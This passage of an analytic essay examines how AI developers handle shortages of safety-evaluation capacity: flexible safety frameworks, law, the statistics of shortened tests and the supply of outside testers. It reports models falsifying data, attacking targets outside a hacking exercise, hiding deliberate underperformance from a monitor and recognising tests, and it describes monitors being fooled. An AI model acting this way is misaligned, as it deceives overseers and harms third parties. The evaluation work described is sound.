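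OpenAI is more flexible about outside testing. When it decides a model needs deeper capability tests, it works with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer that starts looking for testers a week before release can easily find none available.

### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ considerably. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic promotes these recommendations but doesn't commit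 to following them on its own.

It does make some commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
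| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations but doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead largely because competitors are creating similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report that makes this argument.

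Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. The report assesses the danger from the company's models and explains why Anthropic considers their benefits worth the risk. If Anthropic finds between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

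One provision about these reports comes close to a rule for shortages. Anthropic commits to either maintain the safety measures it has described or track and report notable departures from them, generally in a later report. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This expectation doesn't cover temporary changes, and Anthropic sets no limit on how long "temporary" can be. For example, if Anthropic halved its monitoring in January because it was short of reviewers and restored it in March, the public might not read about the change until June.

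The rules for outside review are also flexible. Anthropic must complete a review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can request one at other times. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report before it goes to the board. Reviewers get it within a week of the board receiving it.

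Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. If they can't, Anthropic would still have to ensure that any required review is completed, but it wouldn't have to hold back a model in the meantime. It may later require reviewers to finish before the board considers the report.

Thirty days may be too short for a thorough review. METR's researchers analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the models had been more dangerous than Anthropic believed, the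 public would have learned this from METR only after months of use.

### A threshold that moved

Adjustable rules are most open to abuse when a company is about to trigger one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a recent test case. The company reaches it if, for example, it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice their normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

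The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR reviewed. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog and listed it in its *Risk Report* (2026), and METR calculated from the private version of that report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The timing could still suggest that Anthropic moved the threshold because it was close to meeting it, but such an attempt would have worked for only four months. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

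Anthropic disclosed this less openly, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The consequences are unclear. Anthropic is still evaluating them, and it doesn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, to have met the threshold. Since an outside review is required only when a particular model meets the threshold, the company could meet its threshold without yet having to obtain a review.

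### Legal minimums

If developers can adjust their own rules, only the law can stop them from adjusting too far. Even the European Code of Practice leaves developers some discretion. It gives 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations, so a developer that allowed 12 could still argue that this was enough time.

The code excuses developers that can't find a qualified outside evaluator only if they started searching early, so a company that began looking in launch week couldn't honestly claim the exception. This is stricter than OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

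The code also limits how vague a framework can be. In a passage that METR quotes, signatories commit to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They can revise those levels, but they can't replace them with a promise to use good judgement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves most of the content to them. A developer that allows only 12 days of biological testing could be breaking the law if its framework promises 20, but probably isn't if the framework promises "appropriate" testing. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague promises or add exceptions.

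As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines are small for large AI companies, but the publication rule is valuable because it creates a public record of lasting changes. The rule may not cover a single use of an exception already in the framework.

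Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal obligations. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a separate compliance framework covers California's SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the European code, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

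Keeping separate legal and voluntary documents suits adjustable requirements, because a company can change its more ambitious goals while the legal minimum stays fixed. However, the company can probably also relax the voluntary document without penalty under SB 53. Amodei wants legislation to require more, including risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. If every developer had to meet the same requirements, none could cite a careless rival as a reason to relax them.

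### Whether written exceptions invite cuts

Critics reply that people use the exceptions they are given. If a rule allows exceptions, a manager who wants to shorten a test only has to show that one applies, rather than break the rule and defend doing so.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the 2026 policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company. In a companion post, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its old promises, but argues that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them would make future agreements between companies and governments harder.

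Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was not at the company when it made the promises in the old policy. A commenter on the piece recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. GovAI also fears that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

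All of this is a good reason to distrust a company that has relaxed its rules, but a weaker reason to prefer rules without exceptions, because developers also make cuts without written permission. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to its Superalignment team without any exception, and the team still didn't get the chips. OpenAI also didn't announce the shorter testing periods that the Financial Times reported in 2025. In both cases the public relied heavily on anonymous sources, and there was no published record of who had accepted the shortfall or which work hadn't been done.

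Which approach is safer depends on how much more often a developer would use an exception than break a rule. Suppose a developer goes through ten shortages. Under a strict rule, it secretly cuts tests in three of them and never finishes the tests, so each of the three models spends 180 days in use with a gap in its evidence. That makes 540 days in all. With a written exception, the developer cuts tests in five shortages, but in four of them it finishes the missing tests within 60 days:

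4 × 60 + 1 × 180 = 420 days

The exception is safer here even though the developer uses it more often. If the developer kept finishing four-fifths of the tests on time, the advantage would last until it used the exception in seven of the ten shortages. But if nobody enforced the 60-day limit, five exceptions would leave evidence incomplete for 900 days. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a written exception with a poorly enforced end date can be worse than a strict rule that a company sometimes breaks.

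Companies with flexible rules sometimes do more than those rules require. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier research threshold, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its delays in November 2026 were also voluntary. But voluntary precautions depend on what executives want at the time, and a contingency plan has to work even when they want to release the model.

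### Making an exception answerable

An exception is easier to defend when a particular person has to answer for it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, whose job includes making sure the policy has enough resources. McCandlish would be the natural person to declare a shortage of testers. But a co-founder probably cares whether a model launches, so someone else should approve the exception.

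The public should also be able to compare the original requirement with what the company did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) already does something like this for the company's safety goals. One archived goal was to become, by January 2027, at least as good at getting around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported that it had achieved this in October 2026. It judged the result itself, but readers can still see the exact wording of the goal. A record of exceptions would need to appear sooner than a Risk Report does, ideally before the model's release.

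The most obvious omission from current frameworks is end dates. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the careless rival improves, and Anthropic's temporary departures have no deadline. Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures only about once a year, which is too infrequent for an exception that lasts a month.

METR's work with Anthropic shows how a reviewer can keep some independence. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to models. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

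A developer could combine these protections in one rule. In this hypothetical case, a biology team should have 20 business days with a new model, but two of its four virologists are ill:

- The head of safety may shorten the tests to 12 days, with written approval from a board member who is not an executive.
- Before release, the company publishes a list of the missing tests and the reason for the exception.
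- Only vetted customers can use the model while the exception lasts.
- The exception ends after 30 days, and nobody can renew it. If the tests are still unfinished, the company withdraws the model.
- An outside reviewer publishes an assessment of the completed tests. If the assessment is late, wider release waits for it.

The company would then have a good reason to book a reviewer before it needed one. It couldn't use the exception to release the model to everyone, and customers would know from the start that they might lose access after a month. The reviewer would still have to decide whether 12 days of testing had produced enough evidence to justify even a limited release, which is much harder than checking that the company had followed its own procedure.

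## What a reduced evaluation can show

Whether 12 days of testing can replace 20 depends on what the testers cut. They can repeat each task fewer times, run fewer tasks, or give the model less compute for each attempt. Any of these could halve the resources a test needs, but they harm the result in different ways. Repeating tasks fewer times makes the score less precise by an amount testers can calculate, while giving the model too little compute makes its score too low, and the testers may never find out.

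A developer that has ranked its tests in advance still has to shrink some of those it keeps, so its contingency plan should also specify which of these reductions to use first.

### Fewer repetitions

AI models can give different answers to the same question, so testers usually repeat each task several times and average the results. They tend to fix the number of repetitions before they start. Ten runs, for example, are mostly wasted on a task where the model does the same thing every time, but are too few on a task where the results vary widely.

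In 2026 UK AISI released optstop, a free tool for deciding during a test when to stop it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that has a 97 percent probability by default of containing the model's true success rate, given the results so far and some statistical assumptions. If a model has solved 60 percent of its tasks, the interval might run from 52 to 68 percent, and it narrows as the model makes more attempts.

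Under the precision rule, testing stops when the interval is narrow enough:

upper limit − lower limit < δ

The testers choose δ. Pilditch used 0.05, so testing stopped once the estimate was precise to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies the rule to the repetitions of each task and to each group of tasks, such as all the hacking tasks for one model.

Some results vary so much that narrowing the interval enough would take an impractical number of runs. For these cases, optstop has a stabilisation rule. It fits a straight line through the most recent interval widths and stops the test when the line is nearly flat, because more runs would add little precision. The interval may still be wide then, so testers should check which rule ended the test, which optstop records.

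The tool applies stricter criteria when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a single success at a dangerous task may be the most important result of the evaluation. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ, so with a δ of 0.05, the actual interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. The stabilisation rule also becomes five times stricter.

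Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten repetitions each, or roughly 2,000 runs. Optstop worked in "shadow mode", where it recorded when it would have stopped but let every run go ahead, so Pilditch could compare the shortened test with the full one.

| Scoring | Public benchmarks | Runs saved |
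|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH Level 5, GPQA Diamond (science) and MMLU (general knowledge) | 59–84% |
| Marks from 0 to 10 | WritingBench | 57–92% |
| Continuous score | WritingBench | 93–97% |

The shortened tests gave nearly the same scores as the full ones. The average difference was 0.6 percentage points and the largest was 2.2.

These savings are impressive, but they would probably be smaller for long agent tasks. All four benchmarks consist of questions or writing assignments that a model can finish quickly. An agent evaluation might have only 20 tasks and three attempts at each. If the model succeeded in half of those 60 attempts, a simple 97 percent interval would be about 28 percentage points wide, so the precision rule would never take effect. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller tests offer smaller savings, but adds that each skipped run saves more time when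 runs are long. For example, skipping six attempts of 15 hours each would free 90 hours.

A more serious problem is that optstop can skip entire tasks. In the setting with the largest saving, it would have stopped after 54 runs, leaving at least 146 of the 200 tasks unattempted. This does little harm to an average score, but it could be disastrous if the developer wants to know whether the model can do the one task that would let it take over a power grid. Testers can largely avoid this by putting the most dangerous tasks in a separate group and requiring at least one full attempt at each.

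The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5 percent, so they also never triggered the extra caution that applies below 1 percent. Pilditch tested that feature separately. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. A developer should leave some margin if a result is close to a threshold.

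While a developer still has enough capacity to finish its agent evaluations, it can run optstop in shadow mode on the next few to find out whether the tool suits its own tests. This takes few extra resources and would show how much the tool saves before the developer has to rely on it.

### Fewer tasks

Statistical methods can also choose a small set of tasks that are the most informative about a given model. Pilditch cites one that cuts the number of tasks by up to 90 percent. These methods usually need a bank of tasks whose difficulty is already known from other models, and such a bank rarely exists for a new test of a dangerous ability.

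Even a good bank of tasks can mislead testers about a new model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks. Testers will sometimes be wrong if they assume that a model can do every task easier than the hardest one it has solved.

A shortened benchmark that still ranks models correctly can miss a dangerous ability. For example, a set of 20 tasks could rank ten models correctly but omit the only task that would have shown that the best one can write a working exploit. A developer that has to drop tasks should probably drop several that test the same skill before it drops the only test of another. It should also avoid dropping the longest tasks just because they take the most resources to run, since a new model is most likely to surprise its testers on those tasks.

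### Less compute per attempt

A token budget is the limit testers set on how much text a model may process and produce in one attempt at a task. UK AISI tested frontier models with budgets from small to very large on hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare.

The models succeeded more often with larger token budgets. About 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. A tester who stopped at one million would have recorded those extra successes as failures.

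A low token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the worst ones to lose. On the institute's figures, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. UK AISI estimated how long a hacking task could be, in human working time, before the best models' success rate fell below 80 percent. The limit was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A developer that keeps last year's token limit will probably underestimate its new model by more than it underestimated the old one. Developers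 rely on quick comparisons between models when they are short of time, but these may show only a slight improvement when the new model is actually much better.

More compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but on a test of defensive work, the extra spending often went on more searches after the agent had missed the crucial clue.

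A developer can safely cut the token budget where performance has stopped rising. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. In a shortage, testers could rerun five of the longest tasks on the new model with twice the usual budget. If it solved any that it had failed before, the usual budget could be too small for the rest, although testers would have to repeat the original attempts to rule out luck.

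Suppose a developer has a billion tokens for 50 tasks. It can make ten attempts at each with 2 million tokens, or two attempts with 10 million. Suppose also that the model solves one of the tasks 30 percent of the time with 10 million tokens and never with 2 million. The ten short attempts have no chance of revealing this, while the two long ones have a 51 percent chance:

1 − 0.7^2 = 51%

For a shorter task that the model solves 30 percent of the time with 2 million tokens, ten attempts would be better because they give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The developer should give long tasks a few long attempts and save the repetitions for short ones.

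Testers can also use one long attempt to estimate what several shorter ones would have shown. *Beyond Success Rate* calculated how completed attempts would have scored if each had stopped after spending $0.80, and testers can do the same for any budget smaller than the attempt's own. They can't use this method to get a long attempt's score from a short one, and UK AISI still considers it an open question whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones.

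Repetitions are usually the safest thing to cut, because testers can tell how much precision they have lost and the missing runs are as likely to have raised the score as lowered it. They are much riskier to cut when the harm is rare. When cutting compute per attempt distorts the result, it almost always makes the model look less dangerous than it is. The risk of cutting tasks falls in between and depends on how well the remaining tasks cover the danger.

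### Rare harms

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone asks for one, and testers make n independent attempts. The chance that they see no dangerous answer is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

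p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million similar requests after release would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

Another way to judge a clean result is to ask how much it should change the developer's mind. A model that never gives a dangerous answer always passes, and one with rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n. The ratio between these is the likelihood ratio:

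1 ÷ (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the ratio is about 2.7 after 1,000 clean trials and about 149 after 5,000. A developer that had considered the two kinds of model equally likely should put the chance of the dangerous one at less than 1 percent after 5,000 clean trials, but at 27 percent if it had cut the evaluation to 1,000.

Few models have a harm rate of exactly zero, so *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. These are harder to tell apart, and the ratios drop from 2.7 to 1.6 and from 149 to 12. The paper defines an evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. When the prompts are independent, a clean result reaches the ceiling for evidence of safety, and scoring the same results differently cannot provide stronger evidence.

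The table uses Kaur's comparison for the number of trials. The last column shows how often a model would pass a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| True harm rate | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold | Chance that 520 trials find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

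For common harms, a fairly small test provides good evidence, so a developer that is short of time can reasonably use one. For the rarest harms, no feasible number of prompts would be enough. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the safer model once the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The developer would do better to have its testers actively look for a failure. Kaur calculates that, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single dangerous answer in 520 trials provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

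This is also a reason to be careful with optstop. With Pilditch's settings, a simple calculation suggests about 350 clean runs would satisfy the precision rule, even with the extra caution below 1 percent. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 attempts has a 70 percent chance of completing 350 runs without a failure. For rare and severe harms, testers should set a much smaller δ or a minimum number of runs.

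Comparing two models takes more trials than setting an upper limit for one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given to a coding agent. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth of the tasks, OpenAI could have expected about three flags for Astra and seven for Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

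### When trials aren't independent

All of these calculations assume that each trial is a fresh chance to discover the harm. Testers often write prompts by rewording a small number of templates, however, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 5,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 1,471 independent ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 149 to a little over 4. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but a developer that has to cut prompts can still learn from it that removing reworded versions loses much less evidence than removing whole families.

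An expert red-teamer who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial rather than 100. But that one trial can provide strong evidence. Kaur gives an example, with invented figures, of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds shift ninefold in favour of safety, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would give at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

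A short campaign by skilled people could therefore replace a large automated test, if the developer knows how well the campaign separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. By first running the campaign on a model it knows is dangerous, the developer can measure how often the campaign catches such models, though not how often it wrongly flags acceptable ones. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such dangerous models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

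Test prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. A clean result sets a limit on the harm rate for requests like those in the test. If attackers use another language or hide their requests in a story, the limit may not apply to those requests, however many prompts the testers used.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The trials then wouldn't be independent, because a single decision by the model would determine every result.

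Suppose there is a chance w that a dangerous model recognises the whole test and behaves well throughout. The likelihood ratio for a clean result becomes:

1 ÷ [w + (1 − w) × (1 − p)^n]

This ratio can't exceed 1/w, however large n is. If w is 50 percent, a clean result can at most double the odds that the model is safe. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 5,000 clean trials would give a ratio of just under 2 instead of 149, and a million trials would barely raise it.

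If the model instead recognised each trial separately, with a 50 percent chance each time, the ratio after 5,000 trials would still be about 12, and more trials would keep raising it. So testers need to know what gives the test away. A bigger budget can overcome an odd phrase in some of the prompts, but not a fake company website that appears in all of them.

Test awareness is usually measured by how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests in 16 percent of samples, against 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, but warned that the newer model's awareness might only have become less visible, Forkast reported. The worry is greater with Astra, which would have little need to write down a suspicion that it is being tested. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve,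 without writing out any reasoning, maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol.

Testers can make models less likely to recognise a test by building it from real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. According to the UK AI Security Institute, when it ran real tasks through the same software, the models couldn't reliably tell those tasks from genuine use, but they could still recognise the safety scenarios to some extent. OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks had a similar weakness. The reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of Astra's replays and 0.76 percent of the original conversations, which came from several models.

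Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would behave worse outside it. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence of a real improvement, at least in ordinary coding work. But checks like this take time and staff, so a team short of both may drop them first and keep the runs, which are much less informative without them.

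Recognition could distort capability tests too. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning for signs of this caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this on its own. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try.

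### What testers could establish about Astra

80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that produces a podcast about AI, claims that the testers told OpenAI they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that the company released it anyway. If that is right, a frontier developer has already released a model based on a failed evaluation. The testers' findings in OpenAI's system card support a narrower claim.

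Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra did not falsify any data in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do.

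By the 3/n rule, those 20,000 clean runs put the rate below about 0.015 percent. Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned or misaligned. Its reasons were that Astra had mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest, and that the testing period had been short. Apollo had plenty of runs, but it probably lacked the time to find out whether Astra behaved differently when it didn't suspect a test.

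UK AISI, the other outside tester of Astra's alignment, did find misbehaviour. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise, for example by using a fake identity to slip malicious code into someone else's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. The institute found no sabotage of safety research. It reported worrying abilities relevant to evading monitors, but made no overall judgement about whether monitors could catch Astra because it had run out of time to test Astra as an agent.

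Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes noticed mistakes in it, which made its bad results harder to interpret as well as its good ones. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, it might behave better with real ones. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake is little reassurance that it would not attack real ones.

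80,000 Hours therefore overstates what the testers wrote. Apollo's judgement was about deception and sabotage, and didn't cover, for instance, whether Astra's safeguards against biological misuse worked. Neither tester judged Astra's overall safety. Outside testers could not establish before the release that Astra was aligned, and one of them considered its own reassuring numbers weak evidence. OpenAI also relied on other evidence, including its own comparisons with Sol and the monitoring it had added. Six days after publishing the system card, the company added a warning that the absence of failures in tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

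In an earlier case, in February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as explaining that the model had often mentioned being tested and that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

A contingency plan needs a rule for results like these, because a developer under pressure could easily count an inconclusive test as a pass. Under one hypothetical rule, agreed beforehand by the developer and its testers, an alignment test counts as missing if the model mentions being tested in more than 20 percent of runs, unless the testers can show that it behaves just as well in realistic runs where it doesn't mention this. More runs of the same kind would not satisfy the rule. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks would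 have met it, since the model mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of runs. Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage would have counted as missing, and OpenAI would have had to restrict Astra's work as an agent or give Apollo more than three days.

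## Whether outside testers or AI systems can fill the gap

Giving Apollo Research more time would probably have delayed Astra's launch, but adding testers to work in parallel might not have. A developer that runs short can therefore look for surge capacity (extra people or resources it can bring in quickly) before it cuts tests or postpones a release. The two obvious sources are outside testers and AI systems that can do part of the testers' work.

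### How many testers there are

Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That is useful to a company whose own staff wrote all of its tests. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes only a "handful" of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

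More funding may not quickly increase the number of qualified outside testers. METR had around 35 employees when its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. In October 2024, a group of philanthropic donors committed about $38 million to a project METR shared with the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). METR's job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year, and $71 million would pay 35 people that much for four years.

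Other research groups have also received large sums. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists in its *Funders* a $22.7 million grant from October 2026 and $600,000 for compute in July.

Even a well-funded evaluator can depend on developers for some of its compute and for access to unreleased models. METR, for example, uses a significant amount of free tokens from AI companies.

A developer can hire a commercial tester such as EquiStamp directly, so commercial testers are easier to use at short notice. However, a tester that hopes for another contract may hesitate to report that a model isn't ready. Government institutes don't have that problem. The UK AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. But government testers set their own priorities, so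 a developer can't just order two more weeks of their time.

### What to arrange beforehand

A qualified tester is little help in launch week if the legal terms are still being negotiated. Charnock and colleagues describe the usual precautions, which include non-disclosure agreements, agreed rules for the tests, checks on the people involved and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These reduce the risk that a tester will leak a way around the model's safeguards or take confidential knowledge to a rival. A developer can complete nearly all of this paperwork months before it has a model to test.

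The contract should also specify what the testers will be able to see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- At the first level, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, with little other information. This might suit a minor update.
- At the second, they also get a limited view of its internal workings and substantial information about it, which suits a large jump in capability.
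- At the third, they get full access, including the ability to train the model further. This can suit a case where the release decision depends on their results.

A developer that has arranged only the first level may have plenty of testers in an emergency but find that they can't answer its question.

Outside testing also depends on having a secure environment ready. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing after Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The company announced on 31 August that it had resumed the testing. Hiring another testing company during such a pause wouldn't produce more cyber tests.

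Tests that evaluators prepare in advance can also go out of date before anyone needs them. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, its simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A developer that had saved this test for a shortage would have learned that the new model was very good at hacking, but not how well it would do against a harder network.

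A reserve test is also less useful if the developer has seen the questions, because the developer may have trained the model on similar ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, has run a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. An evaluator could use the same arrangement to keep a set of prompts secret until a shortage.

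### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to its own staff's. Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, except for a few kinds of confidential information.

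Anthropic also has two lower tiers of evaluator. Those in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. In a shortage, the lowest tier is probably the easiest to expand because a narrow review requires less access. The public may then hear about the added reviews only if Anthropic allows their publication.

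Embedded staff can run tests that outsiders can't. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A tester with only the finished model could not have discovered the weakness or the likely remedy.

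Counting embedded evaluators as spare staff would still be a mistake. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, and a bank can't ask its inspector to fill in for an absent risk manager. If the six METR researchers took over Anthropic's unfinished biology tests, they would be reviewing their own work.

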